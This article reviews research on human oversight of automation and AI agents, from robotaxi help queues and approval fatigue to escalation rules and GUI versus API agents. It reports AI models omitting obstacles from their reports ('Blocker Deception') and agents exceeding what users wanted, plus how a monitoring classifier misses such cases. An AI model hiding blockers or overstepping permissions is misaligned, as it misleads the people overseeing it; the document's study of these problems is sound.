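The following figures illustrate how quickly delays build up and are not an estimate of what happened in San Francisco. Suppose a power cut affects 1,000 cars, and each sends one help request for every three minutes it drives. The staff can answer 8,600 requests an hour, about what 70 people could handle at 29 seconds per request.

If nobody had to wait, the cars would send 20,000 requests an hour. The staff cannot answer that many, so they are busy all the time, and each car gets an answer once every

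1,000 / 8,600 hours ≈ 0.116 hours ≈ 7 minutes.

A car drives for three of those seven minutes and spends the other four waiting for an answer to its request. That is 57% of its time, so at any moment about 570 of the 1,000 cars are stopped at a junction or in a lane.

The backlog does not grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. But the wait rises faster than the number of cars. The table shows how changing each assumption on its own affects the result.

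| Change | Time per request | Share of time staff are busy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 minutes | 100% |
| 2,000 cars affected | 11 minutes | 100% |
| Twice as many staff | About 30 seconds | Nearly 100% |
| Half the cars taken off the road | About 30 seconds | Nearly 100% |
| Cars ask a third as often | About 30 seconds | 74% |

The 30-second results assume that requests arrive evenly, so they are optimistic where staff have almost no spare time. Reducing how often the cars request help would give staff more spare time without adding people.

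The model leaves out how stopped cars block each other. In pictures of the jams, Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others. If five are lined up at a junction, answering the last four achieves nothing until someone releases the car at the front. A system that answers requests in order of arrival, or treats each car separately, can therefore waste much of its staff's time. Smith has seen requests poorly sorted and assigned elsewhere in the industry, and thinks this can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone.

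### Asking less, stopping earlier

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars request human help. It began sending them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. The calculation supports this choice, since cutting requests by a given percentage helps more than increasing staff by the same percentage. Waymo also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews.

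The drawback is that the software now crosses more of these junctions without human confirmation. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that it handles them well, but Waymo has not said in how many of them a person corrected the car, so it is unclear how useful the confirmations were. Its post announcing the update does not report a test of it under a comparable load.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles ran into trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road. In the illustration, taking half the cars off the road works as well as doubling the staff. But the company has to do this before the cars get stuck, because a car stuck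 in a junction needs help to leave.

A company could set the trigger in advance, for example by accepting no new rides in an area once the average wait passes 30 seconds. Smith argues for larger-scale planning, with developers and local officials preparing together for lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and blocked roads. Smith also objects to calling it a safe fallback when a car pauses in a live traffic lane in a way a human driver would not.

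### The ironies of automation

More staff and shorter queues do not help if reviewers have stopped paying attention. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's paper about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why this happens. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who has to watch a system that nearly always works and take over when it doesn't. Attention fades during long, uneventful watching, and a person who rarely does the work loses the skill to do it. As the automation improves, its supervisor gets less practice and the remaining cases become more unusual.

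Robotaxis may be moving in this direction. Stationary obstacles now account for only a small share of the requests for help from Motional's cars, but the company's staff still have to be ready for the rest.

A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the system gave no warning. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), an essay about coding agents, describes a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues. People with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, while people with no aid missed 3%. Those with the aid had stopped watching for problems themselves, though it may still have helped them when it did give a warning.

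The essay's example of skill loss is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand, reacted wrongly. A crash has many causes, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

### Approval fatigue

A developer who uses a coding agent may see dozens of approval prompts in a day, nearly all for harmless commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of the prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

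These rates do not prove that users are careless, because most commands deserve approval and a plan gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is much better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment without knowing which behaviour was under study. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

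The testers caught only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so requiring both to approve a command would have stopped 943, barely more than the check stopped alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic interprets this as people getting worse over time, which is probably right, although testers who click through quickly may also see more prompts. Fatigue within one session explains only a small part of the failure, because testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even near the start. Many may already have had the habit of clicking through prompts, or may not have understood the command.

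A developer whose live database is at risk might read permission prompts more carefully than a paid tester with nothing at stake. But many developers avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### Letting software handle the routine approvals

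Anthropic's remedy is auto mode, in which a second model checks actions that could do real damage. It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence what it approves.

The check also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily permitted it to overwrite the project's history.

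Combining figures from the two tests gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions that need a check, and ten of them are dangerous. A person who approves each one faces 10,000 prompts and, at the testers' rate, stops one or two of the ten. The automated check stops about nine and wrongly blocks about 40 harmless actions, though the agent finds another way to do most of those. The real gap could be narrower, because real dangerous commands are often less obvious than the planted ones.

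Evidence from actual use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is less reliable because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

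Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Auto mode may be worse than manual review for people who already read each command carefully. The strongest argument for auto mode is that it removes thousands of trivial decisions, which get people into the habit of clicking without reading.

### Watching instead of approving

Some people supervise an agent by letting it run and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between messages from the user.)

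Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to actively monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but not every interruption catches a mistake. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering. The study does not measure how many harmful actions users noticed in time.

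Its data on other companies' agents suggest that people supervise agents less on more complex work. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications and had no access to reviews that took place elsewhere.

### Checking a finished task

Reviewing the whole result avoids the stream of prompts, but it brings back automation bias in another form. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

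In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the youth price and made an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Another saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway.

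The second study tried three ways to summarise what the agent had done. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. The participants' explanations are more informative, because those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the agent's overall plan more clearly than a badly executed step within it, so people can miss the error when the plan is sensible.

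The third study tested a new interface built around requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Participants who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary interface. Overall accuracy was 77% compared with 73%, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one did not help them catch any more errors. It also raised their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

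The study had 12 participants, so all of these effects are uncertain, and the speed gain could be due to chance. Participants could also use the web freely, so many did the task themselves, which few people would do at work. The study is still a good reason to test an oversight tool by counting the errors people catch with it, because users' confidence or their liking for the tool would have been misleading.

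### Keeping reviewers alert and in practice

Companies sometimes respond to a missed error by adding another approval step. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites research by DORA, a programme that studies software teams, which found that approval by outside boards delayed changes but did not make them fail less often. The essay also describes *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments. Better code could explain some of this change, as could reviewers reading less of it.

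Planting an error is one way to tell these explanations apart. Anthropic did this with its paid testers, and a company could do it with its own reviewers by occasionally inserting a harmless fake and counting how many people catch it. If only 14% do, the company knows that its human check is mostly ineffective. Such tests may also keep reviewers more alert by making errors less rare, though none of the studies above measured this.

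Staff need regular practice to keep the skills required to take over from automation. A company can switch the automation off in a drill or a simulator and time how long its staff take to regain safe control. A robotaxi operator could rehearse a citywide power cut with ordinary Saturday staffing, and a business whose agent processes refunds could have employees handle a day's cases without it.

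## When should a software agent call for a person?

An agent needs a rule for escalation, which is its own decision to pass a case to a person. Escalating every case would save no work, but people can't catch mistakes in cases they never see. The rule is simple arithmetic, but it depends on an accurate estimate of how likely the agent is to be right, and the models that researchers have tested often get this estimate wrong.

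### The escalation rule

Let *p* be the agent's chance of being right, *L* the loss from a wrong action, *c* the cost of asking a person and *h* the chance that the person gets it wrong. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, the company pays *c*, and the person may still make the mistake, so the expected cost is *c* + *hL*. The agent should escalate when

**(1 − *p*)*L* > *c* + *hL*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *h* − *c*/*L***

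Suppose a wrong refund costs $200, asking an employee takes $4 of their time, and the employee is wrong 1% of the time. The agent should ask when its confidence is below 1 − 0.01 − 4/200 = 0.97. Asking costs $6 on average, including the employee's mistakes. Acting alone costs an average of $20 at 90% confidence and $2 at 99%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for a small model that hands its work to a larger one.

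The threshold depends heavily on how much a mistake would cost. With the other numbers unchanged, it is 98.8% for a $2,000 mistake and 79% for a $20 mistake. For a $4 mistake, the agent should never ask, because the request costs as much as the mistake. An agent that uses one fixed threshold for all its actions will ask too often when mistakes are trivial and too rarely when they are expensive.

The rule also assumes that the person is equally likely to be wrong whatever the agent proposes, which is reasonable when an employee decides the case from scratch. An employee who only approves or refuses the agent's proposals errs mostly on bad ones, especially after approving hundreds of good ones. If such a reviewer catches a share *d* of the bad proposals and never refuses a good one, asking is worthwhile only when (1 − *p*)*dL* > *c*. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous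 commands. At that rate, the threshold in the refund example drops from 97% to about 85%, so an agent that is 90% confident would waste money by asking.

### Why confidence has to match results

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent succeeds, so that actions given 97% confidence succeed 97% of the time. If the refund agent overstates its confidence by five percentage points, it treats a case with a true 92% chance of success as a 97% case and acts alone, at an expected cost of $16 instead of $6. Shaikh proves that, at the threshold above, the average extra cost per decision is at most *L* times the average gap between the estimated and true chances of success. Here, that limit is $200 × 0.05 = $10.

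Shaikh concludes that developers gain more from improving calibration than from refining the decision rule. The worst cases are when the agent is confidently wrong. In one simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the failing cases produce the same signals as successful ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent escalated 37% of cases instead of 47%, even though it needed more help.

An agent needs calibrated confidence to decide when to call for a person, but calibration alone is not enough. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but no one can tell from its reports which fifth of the tasks to hand over.

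In long tasks, an agent can have calibrated confidence in each step without having calibrated confidence in the whole run. Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time will both succeed 90% of the time if their failures always coincide, 81% if the failures are independent and 80% if they never coincide. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, examined runs of up to 50 steps by four models. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over a whole run also hid overconfidence that appeared only late, so developers should check calibration at several points in a long task.

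### From declining to answer to handing over midway

The choice between acting and asking is older than language-model agents. In selective prediction, a program may decline to answer when its confidence is low. With a higher confidence threshold, it answers fewer cases but gets a larger share of them right. The decision to decline depends only on the program's confidence, not on who will receive the declined cases.

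Learning to defer takes into account how well the person receiving a case is likely to handle it. Developers train the agent and its rule for handing over cases together, using records of the human expert's performance. An agent that is 80% sure of an insurance code should keep the case if the clerks get that code right only 70% of the time. For this training, the company needs examples of its clerks' decisions, including the wrong ones.

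Both methods usually decide once per case, but an agent can reconsider after every step. In Shaikh's sequential version, the agent updates its estimated chance of success at each step, using signals such as the model's uncertainty about the next word. It then either hands the case to a person or takes another step, which uses more resources but provides a little more information.

An agent that is unsure whether to call for a person can benefit from waiting, because its next step may settle the doubt. In a simulation of 40-step tasks, a rule that ignored this benefit escalated 68% of cases, most of them at the first step, and got 93.4% right. A rule that included it escalated 40%, got 96.0% right and cost less. The simulated helper was equally good at easy and hard cases, which inflates the accuracy figures. A first test with two real coding models confirmed two of Shaikh's three predictions,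 although it used a fixed threshold instead of the full method.

Shaikh's model only writes text, so one more step just uses a little computing, whereas an agent with tools might empty a database in its next step. Such an agent can put off calling a person while its steps are reversible, but it should apply the full escalation rule before any step it cannot undo.

### Missing information and missing ability

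An agent may call for a person because it needs information or because it needs someone to do part of the work. Suppose a customer with two bookings writes "please cancel my booking". The agent knows how to cancel either one and only needs to ask the customer which. Handing the case to an employee would only add a delay, since the employee would have to ask the same question. But if the agent cannot operate the booking system's menu, the customer's answer won't help, and a person has to take control.

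If a person's answer would raise the agent's chance of success from *p* to *p′*, the question is worth asking when (*p′* − *p*)*L* exceeds the cost of asking, where *L* is the loss from failure. With a $200 loss, an answer that raises the booking agent's chance from 50% to 99% is worth $98. An answer that raises it from 96% to 98% is worth $4, which may not justify interrupting anyone.

An agent can also be confident about how to do a task without knowing what its user wants. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* that people often didn't mention preferences, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent go against them. The instructions alone give the agent little reason to doubt its choice, so showing the user the product before paying for it would catch the mistake more reliably than a confidence threshold.

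### How readily language models escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested how eight language models choose between acting and asking a person. On four datasets of recorded human decisions or behaviour, the models had to predict whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A side check used a fifth dataset of ethical dilemmas for driverless cars, and the six models tested on it escalated between 68% and 100% of the dilemmas.

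In each test, a model first made a prediction and explained it in one sentence. The prompt usually included a statistic indicating how accurate the prediction was likely to be, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then saw its own prediction and chose to implement it or escalate. The researchers ran 250 cases in most conditions and fitted a line to the results to find the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

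| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right. The prompts did not specify how bad a mistake or an escalation would be, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could see far fewer escalations without changing any instructions. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

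The researchers then left out the accuracy statistic and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while true accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Two-thirds of the estimates for particular models and types of case were too high. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments.

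Next, the researchers tried to correct the thresholds. They assumed that a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation and that the person is never wrong, so a model should escalate when its accuracy is below 75%. The table gives the share of decisions that followed this rule.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| States the cost of a mistake | 63.9% | 75.8% |
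| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The prompts in the first row did not mention the costs, so that row is not evidence of bad judgement. The second row is more informative, because Qwen3.5-9B made almost no use of the costs until it could also reason at length. The runs with longer reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so their scores are less certain.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got better results by training Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that read the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the relative cost of a mistake, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made almost every decision correctly, including every one about films, which were not in the training data. When the prompt omitted the accuracy statistic, the model's score on hotel bookings and loans fell to about 84%. It generated its own figure, usually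 between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. When a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation, it got only 48% to 68% of decisions right.

The training therefore taught the model a calculation that a line of ordinary code could do, and left the harder problem of estimating accuracy unsolved. A working agent rarely has a reliable accuracy figure for a given case. Its owner can approximate one by recording how often the agent succeeds at each type of task, then apply the threshold in the software around the model. These records take time to collect and may become inaccurate when the model changes. All eight models have newer successors or rivals, so their thresholds are of limited use now. But those thresholds varied widely, which is a good reason to measure any new model before relying on it to escalate.

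### People who step in and agents that ask

An agent has to notice a problem before it can ask for help. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of 436 tasks in professional software, compares two ways of involving an expert, tested only in the code editor VSCode with GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL. In one, the expert watched the agent and took over when it made a serious error or was about to do something irreversible. In the other, the agent could ask for help by stating its reason and exactly what it needed, and the expert did what it requested.

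| Model and tasks | Alone | Expert decides to take over | Agent asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, simple | 55.6% | 100% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, harder | 26.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, simple | 38.9% | 100% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, harder | 6.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% |

Neither model asked for help on the simple tasks, although GPT-5 failed 44% of them and Qwen2.5-VL failed 61%. On the harder tasks, GPT-5 asked for help 0.3 times per task, while the expert took over 2.9 times. For Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 0.2 and 3.9. The percentages are consistent with a test of 18 simple and 15 harder tasks. If so, being able to ask for help gained each model one extra success.

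The comparison favours the watching expert, who could correct any error, over the expert who waited for a request. Besides the time spent watching, the watching expert spent 16 to 21 seconds operating the software per simple task and 48 to 62 seconds per harder task. Across all the applications in the benchmark, people need about 15 seconds to do a whole simple task and 83 seconds for a harder one. VSCode tasks may take longer than average, but the expert probably did much of the work. *ProSoftArena* is therefore better evidence that agents fail to ask for help than that takeovers save labour.

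Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CowPilot*, measured the human share of the work more directly. Their browser extension shows the agent's next action for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the user objects. The user can also pause the agent, do a few steps and let it resume. On 27 web tasks, an agent running on GPT-4o succeeded 48% of the time alone and 95% with a person's help. The person did an average of 1.1 of the 7.5 steps per task, or 15.2%. People working without the agent succeeded 89% of the time and averaged 9.9 steps.

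Three of the researchers served as the users, so they knew the system far better than a typical customer would. The difference between 95% and 89% is fewer than two of the 27 tasks. The 15.2% counts only the steps people performed, not the suggestions they had to read and judge. With a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, people did 47% of the steps, and person and agent together succeeded 81% of the time, less often than people working alone. A weak agent can therefore take up its supervisor's time and still lower the success rate.

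Piao, Min and colleagues (2025) report the most impressive percentages in *AgentBay*, which describes a sandbox service from Alibaba Cloud. They chose three obstacles that often stop web agents and tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on each. The agent read text covered by a floating advertisement 27% of the time alone and 97% of the time with human help. Human help also raised its success rate on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors, from 64% to 95%. On tasks that required a password, the agent succeeded 100% of the time with help, but it had no password of its own, so it could not have succeeded alone.

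Piao and colleagues do not give the number of attempts, and they describe the evaluation as "with hypothetical data" in their list of contributions, so the percentages are best read as an illustration. Even if they are accurate, they apply only to tasks that contain one of these obstacles. If 5% of an agent's tasks involve a CAPTCHA, raising success on those from 64% to 95% adds about 1.6 percentage points to its overall success rate.

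Another limitation of all three studies is that a willing person was available throughout. They show that people can rescue many short tasks on a screen. A company could not use the studies' success rates to plan for staff who supervise dozens of agents, or for tasks that take a specialist an hour to understand.

### When users step in

Guo and colleagues asked a wider group of 20 people to each complete 20 web tasks with the CowPilot agent, ten standard and ten of their own choice. On average, people did 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a standard task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task they chose. They stepped in to correct errors, enforce preferences and handle awkward page elements such as drop-down menus.

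The researchers sorted the participants into four groups by how often and how late they intervened, how much they did, and whether they returned control:

- hands-off users rarely intervened;
- hands-on users intervened often and did a lot of the work;
- collaborative users made short corrections and consistently handed control back;
- takeover users stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves.

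The researchers set the number of groups at four, and 20 people are too few to show how common each style is. The differences still matter for design, because returning control automatically after each correction would suit a collaborative user but annoy a takeover user.

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict at which steps a user would intervene. They report that training raised accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. Their best model predicted 85.3% of steps correctly, but a program that always predicts "no intervention" has the same accuracy because interventions are rare. The trained model is more useful because it identifies some of the interventions, but its F1 score for them (a measure that penalises both missed interventions and false alarms) was only 0.30 out of 1.

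In a follow-up, an agent used these predictions to decide when to check with the user. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated the original agent. Twelve of the 16 had never used the original, and the researchers did not assign people to the two versions at random. The ratings suggest that users were more satisfied, but they do not show that the agent asked when help would have prevented an error.

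### Obstacles that agents leave out

Some agents don't mention obstacles that block their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that these models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in the coding agent Codex substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

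An omission like this is worse than a low success rate, because the user receives what looks like finished work and has no reason to check it. An escalation threshold does not help if the agent never reports its doubt. Better instructions are easy to try, but they work only if the model follows them.

The software around the model can supply a second signal. It executes every tool call, so it already has a record of the missing file. It could compare the failed calls with the agent's final report and alert a person if the report leaves one out. It could also pause an agent that repeats the same failed action several times, which is one of the signs that prompted CowPilot's users to step in. These triggers will produce some false alarms, since agents often recover from a failed call by another route. They will also miss wrong actions that produce no error message, so the actions that could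 do the most damage still need a separate check.

### A good handover

A request for help is only useful if the person can act on it quickly. Suppose a customer says a parcel never arrived, but the courier has a signature for it. An agent that sends an employee the message "refund failed" leaves that employee to reconstruct the whole case. It could instead send this:

> A $180 refund is on hold. The customer says the parcel did not arrive, but the courier's record shows a signature. The policy does not cover disputed deliveries. I have not paid or promised anything. You could refund the customer, send a replacement, or ask the courier for a copy of the signature.

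The message should give the reason for stopping, the current state and the available options. It should also link to the original evidence, because an employee who reads only the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake. Good handovers make it worthwhile to ask about more cases. In the refund example, if a clear handover cuts the cost of a request from $4 to $2, the escalation threshold rises from 97% to 98%.

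The person also needs the work the agent has done so far. Shaikh proposes handing over the partial reasoning, intermediate results, retrieved evidence and a history of tool calls and their results. AgentBay goes further by letting the agent and the person control the same running session, so whoever takes over finds the same page open and the same form half filled in. A shared session suits a problem on the screen, such as a menu the agent cannot operate. If the person has to make a judgement about policy, a short written case is faster to read than a live desktop.

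A handover also needs a default for when nobody answers. CowPilot carries out the proposed action if the user doesn't respond within five seconds, which is sensible for opening a menu but dangerous for a payment. An agent waiting for a decision on a payment should hold it, tell the customer about the delay if necessary, and work on something else.

When an agent takes back control from a person, it needs to know what the person changed, because its own record is out of date. If an employee issues a refund and the agent resumes from its old record, it may issue the refund again. Huq and colleagues record what the person clicks and types, then use a language model to turn that into a list of actions, which the agent reads before it continues. The agent should also check the current page or database, since the list may omit the effects of those actions.

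A recording of what a person does after taking over from the agent can also capture secrets. If the person types a password and the system passes every keystroke to the model, it discloses the password that the handover was meant to protect. The system should leave password fields out of the recording and tell the agent only that the login succeeded.

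## Does integration with a specific application make an agent more reliable?

A GUI agent operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, and people often have to step in because it cannot find a button or operate a drop-down menu. A developer can remove such obstacles by connecting the agent directly to the application, through an API or a set of tools written for that application. A direct connection usually makes an agent faster and its actions easier to check, but test results differ on whether it helps the agent complete more tasks.

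### One calendar entry, two routes

Suppose a user asks an agent to move Tuesday's one-hour meeting with Priya from 3 pm to 4 pm. A GUI agent might work like this:

1. It takes a screenshot of the calendar and clicks through to the right week.
2. It picks out the meeting from the others and opens it.
3. It clicks "edit", opens the start-time menu and scrolls to 4 pm.
4. It clicks "save" and answers a pop-up about notifying the guests.
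5. It takes another screenshot to check that the meeting has moved.

With an API, the agent looks up the meeting's identifier and then sends one request:

`update_event(id="m482", start="2026-12-08T16:00", end="2026-12-08T17:00")`

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* and argue that the single call is faster and less prone to error, because a mistake at any click can spoil the rest. If each action independently succeeds 99% of the time, a sequence of twelve clicks succeeds 89% of the time and a sequence of two calls 98%. At 99.9% per action, the figures are 98.8% and 99.8%, so the API's reliability advantage shrinks as agents get better at clicking.

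The call's arguments are typed, meaning that each has a name and a required format, so the agent does not have to find the right box on a page. The calendar service can check the arguments before changing anything and reject a meeting that ends before it starts. If the user has no right to edit the meeting, the service returns an error identifying the problem, whereas a screen might only show a greyed-out button.

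This call is also safe to repeat after a lost connection, unlike the refund request described earlier, because a second attempt leaves the meeting at 4 pm. A call that moved the meeting "one hour later" would move it to 5 pm on the second attempt. The developer has to design for repetition, for example by giving each request a unique number so the service can ignore duplicates.

None of this ensures that the change is the right one. As Zhu and Cai point out, a call's arguments can be valid and still wrong. If Priya has two meetings on Tuesday and the agent looks up the wrong one, the service will move that meeting without returning an error.

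### What the screen supplies

Designers build a lot of help for people into an application's screens. A calendar, for example, fills in the time zone, the usual meeting length and a reminder, and shows the meetings on either side so that a clash is easy to see. An agent using the API has to request this information or supply it itself, and it may not know that it needs to.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, studied agents that controlled desktop applications through typed commands. Some agents created the right object but gave it the wrong internal name or default value. The application sets these automatically when someone uses the menus. Other agents guessed at rules they could not learn from the commands.

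The user interface can also have safeguards that the API lacks. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but its API deleted PocketOS's data immediately.

Some functions are available only through an app's on-screen interface. Zhang and colleagues note that makers of mobile apps often restrict outside access to keep control of their products. Other tasks are visual, such as copying the figures from a photographed receipt or drawing freehand. A person watching the screen can also follow the agent's work and interrupt it.

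### How the choice of tasks affects the result

The largest lead for typed commands comes from *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Agents that used typed commands to operate an Android phone, without seeing its screen, succeeded 60.7% to 68.9% of the time on tasks created for the study, compared with 22.2% to 33.3% for GUI agents.

The tasks were ones that are awkward to do on a touchscreen, such as deleting every file of one type, finding the three largest categories of spending, and checking whether anyone had sent a text during the day's meetings. GUI agents failed at least 89% of the time on tasks like the last one, which combine information from several apps. The result is useful because people do want phones to do such things, but it is little evidence about tasks that take only a few taps.

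On two existing benchmarks, the best command-line agent had a much smaller lead over the best GUI agent that the researchers ran themselves, scoring 71.8% to 69.3% on AndroidWorld and 51.9% to 43.2% on MobileWorld. Even these leads may be due to the models, since the command-line agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and the GUI agents used much smaller open models. A command-line agent using MiniMax M2.7 scored 55.2% on AndroidWorld, below all three GUI agents.

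The command-line agents could query the phone's databases directly and run almost any command, so their results support giving agents programmatic access, but not necessarily limiting them to a small set of defined actions.

### Missing functions

An agent limited to a narrow set of tools can fail because the function it needs is missing. *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) set 201 tasks in ten desktop applications for an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent completed 53.2% of the tasks when it had only the applications' tools, which it reached through MCP, a standard for connecting agents to other software. It completed 70.6% when it used the screen instead and 75.1% when it had both.

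The "GUI-only" agent could also run shell commands, so its 70.6% overstates what it could have done by clicking alone. The gap between 70.6% and 75.1% amounts to nine tasks.

Missing functions caused 48% of the failures in the tools-only version. If the developers had supplied those functions and the agent had then succeeded each time, its success rate would have risen to about 76%. That assumption is optimistic, but the estimate suggests that gaps in the tools' coverage explain most or all of their deficit.

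The results also depend on the length of the task, measured by the number of steps a person needs on the screen:

| Steps for a person | Screen and shell | Tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 90.4% | 63.0% | 90.4% |
| 5 to 10 | 72.3% | 51.8% | 74.7% |
| More than 10 | 35.6% | 40.0% | 51.1% |

Tools helped most on long tasks, as expected if errors compound. But the longest group had only 45 tasks, and the agent completed just two more of them with tools than with the screen. The agent also had a 300-second time limit, which caused about a fifth of its failures with the screen and none with tools alone. A longer limit might have narrowed the gap.

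Zhou and colleagues made a stricter comparison. They used 440 tasks in 18 applications, gave both kinds of agent the same goals and starting files, and checked the results with the same program. GUI agents could use only the screen. Command-line agents could change the files only through a fixed set of commands for each application. Three models took the test both ways:

| Model | Screen | Application commands |
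|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

GPT-5.5 scored 48.2% with the commands, so a newer model can partly make up for poor tools. The researchers did not test it on the screen.

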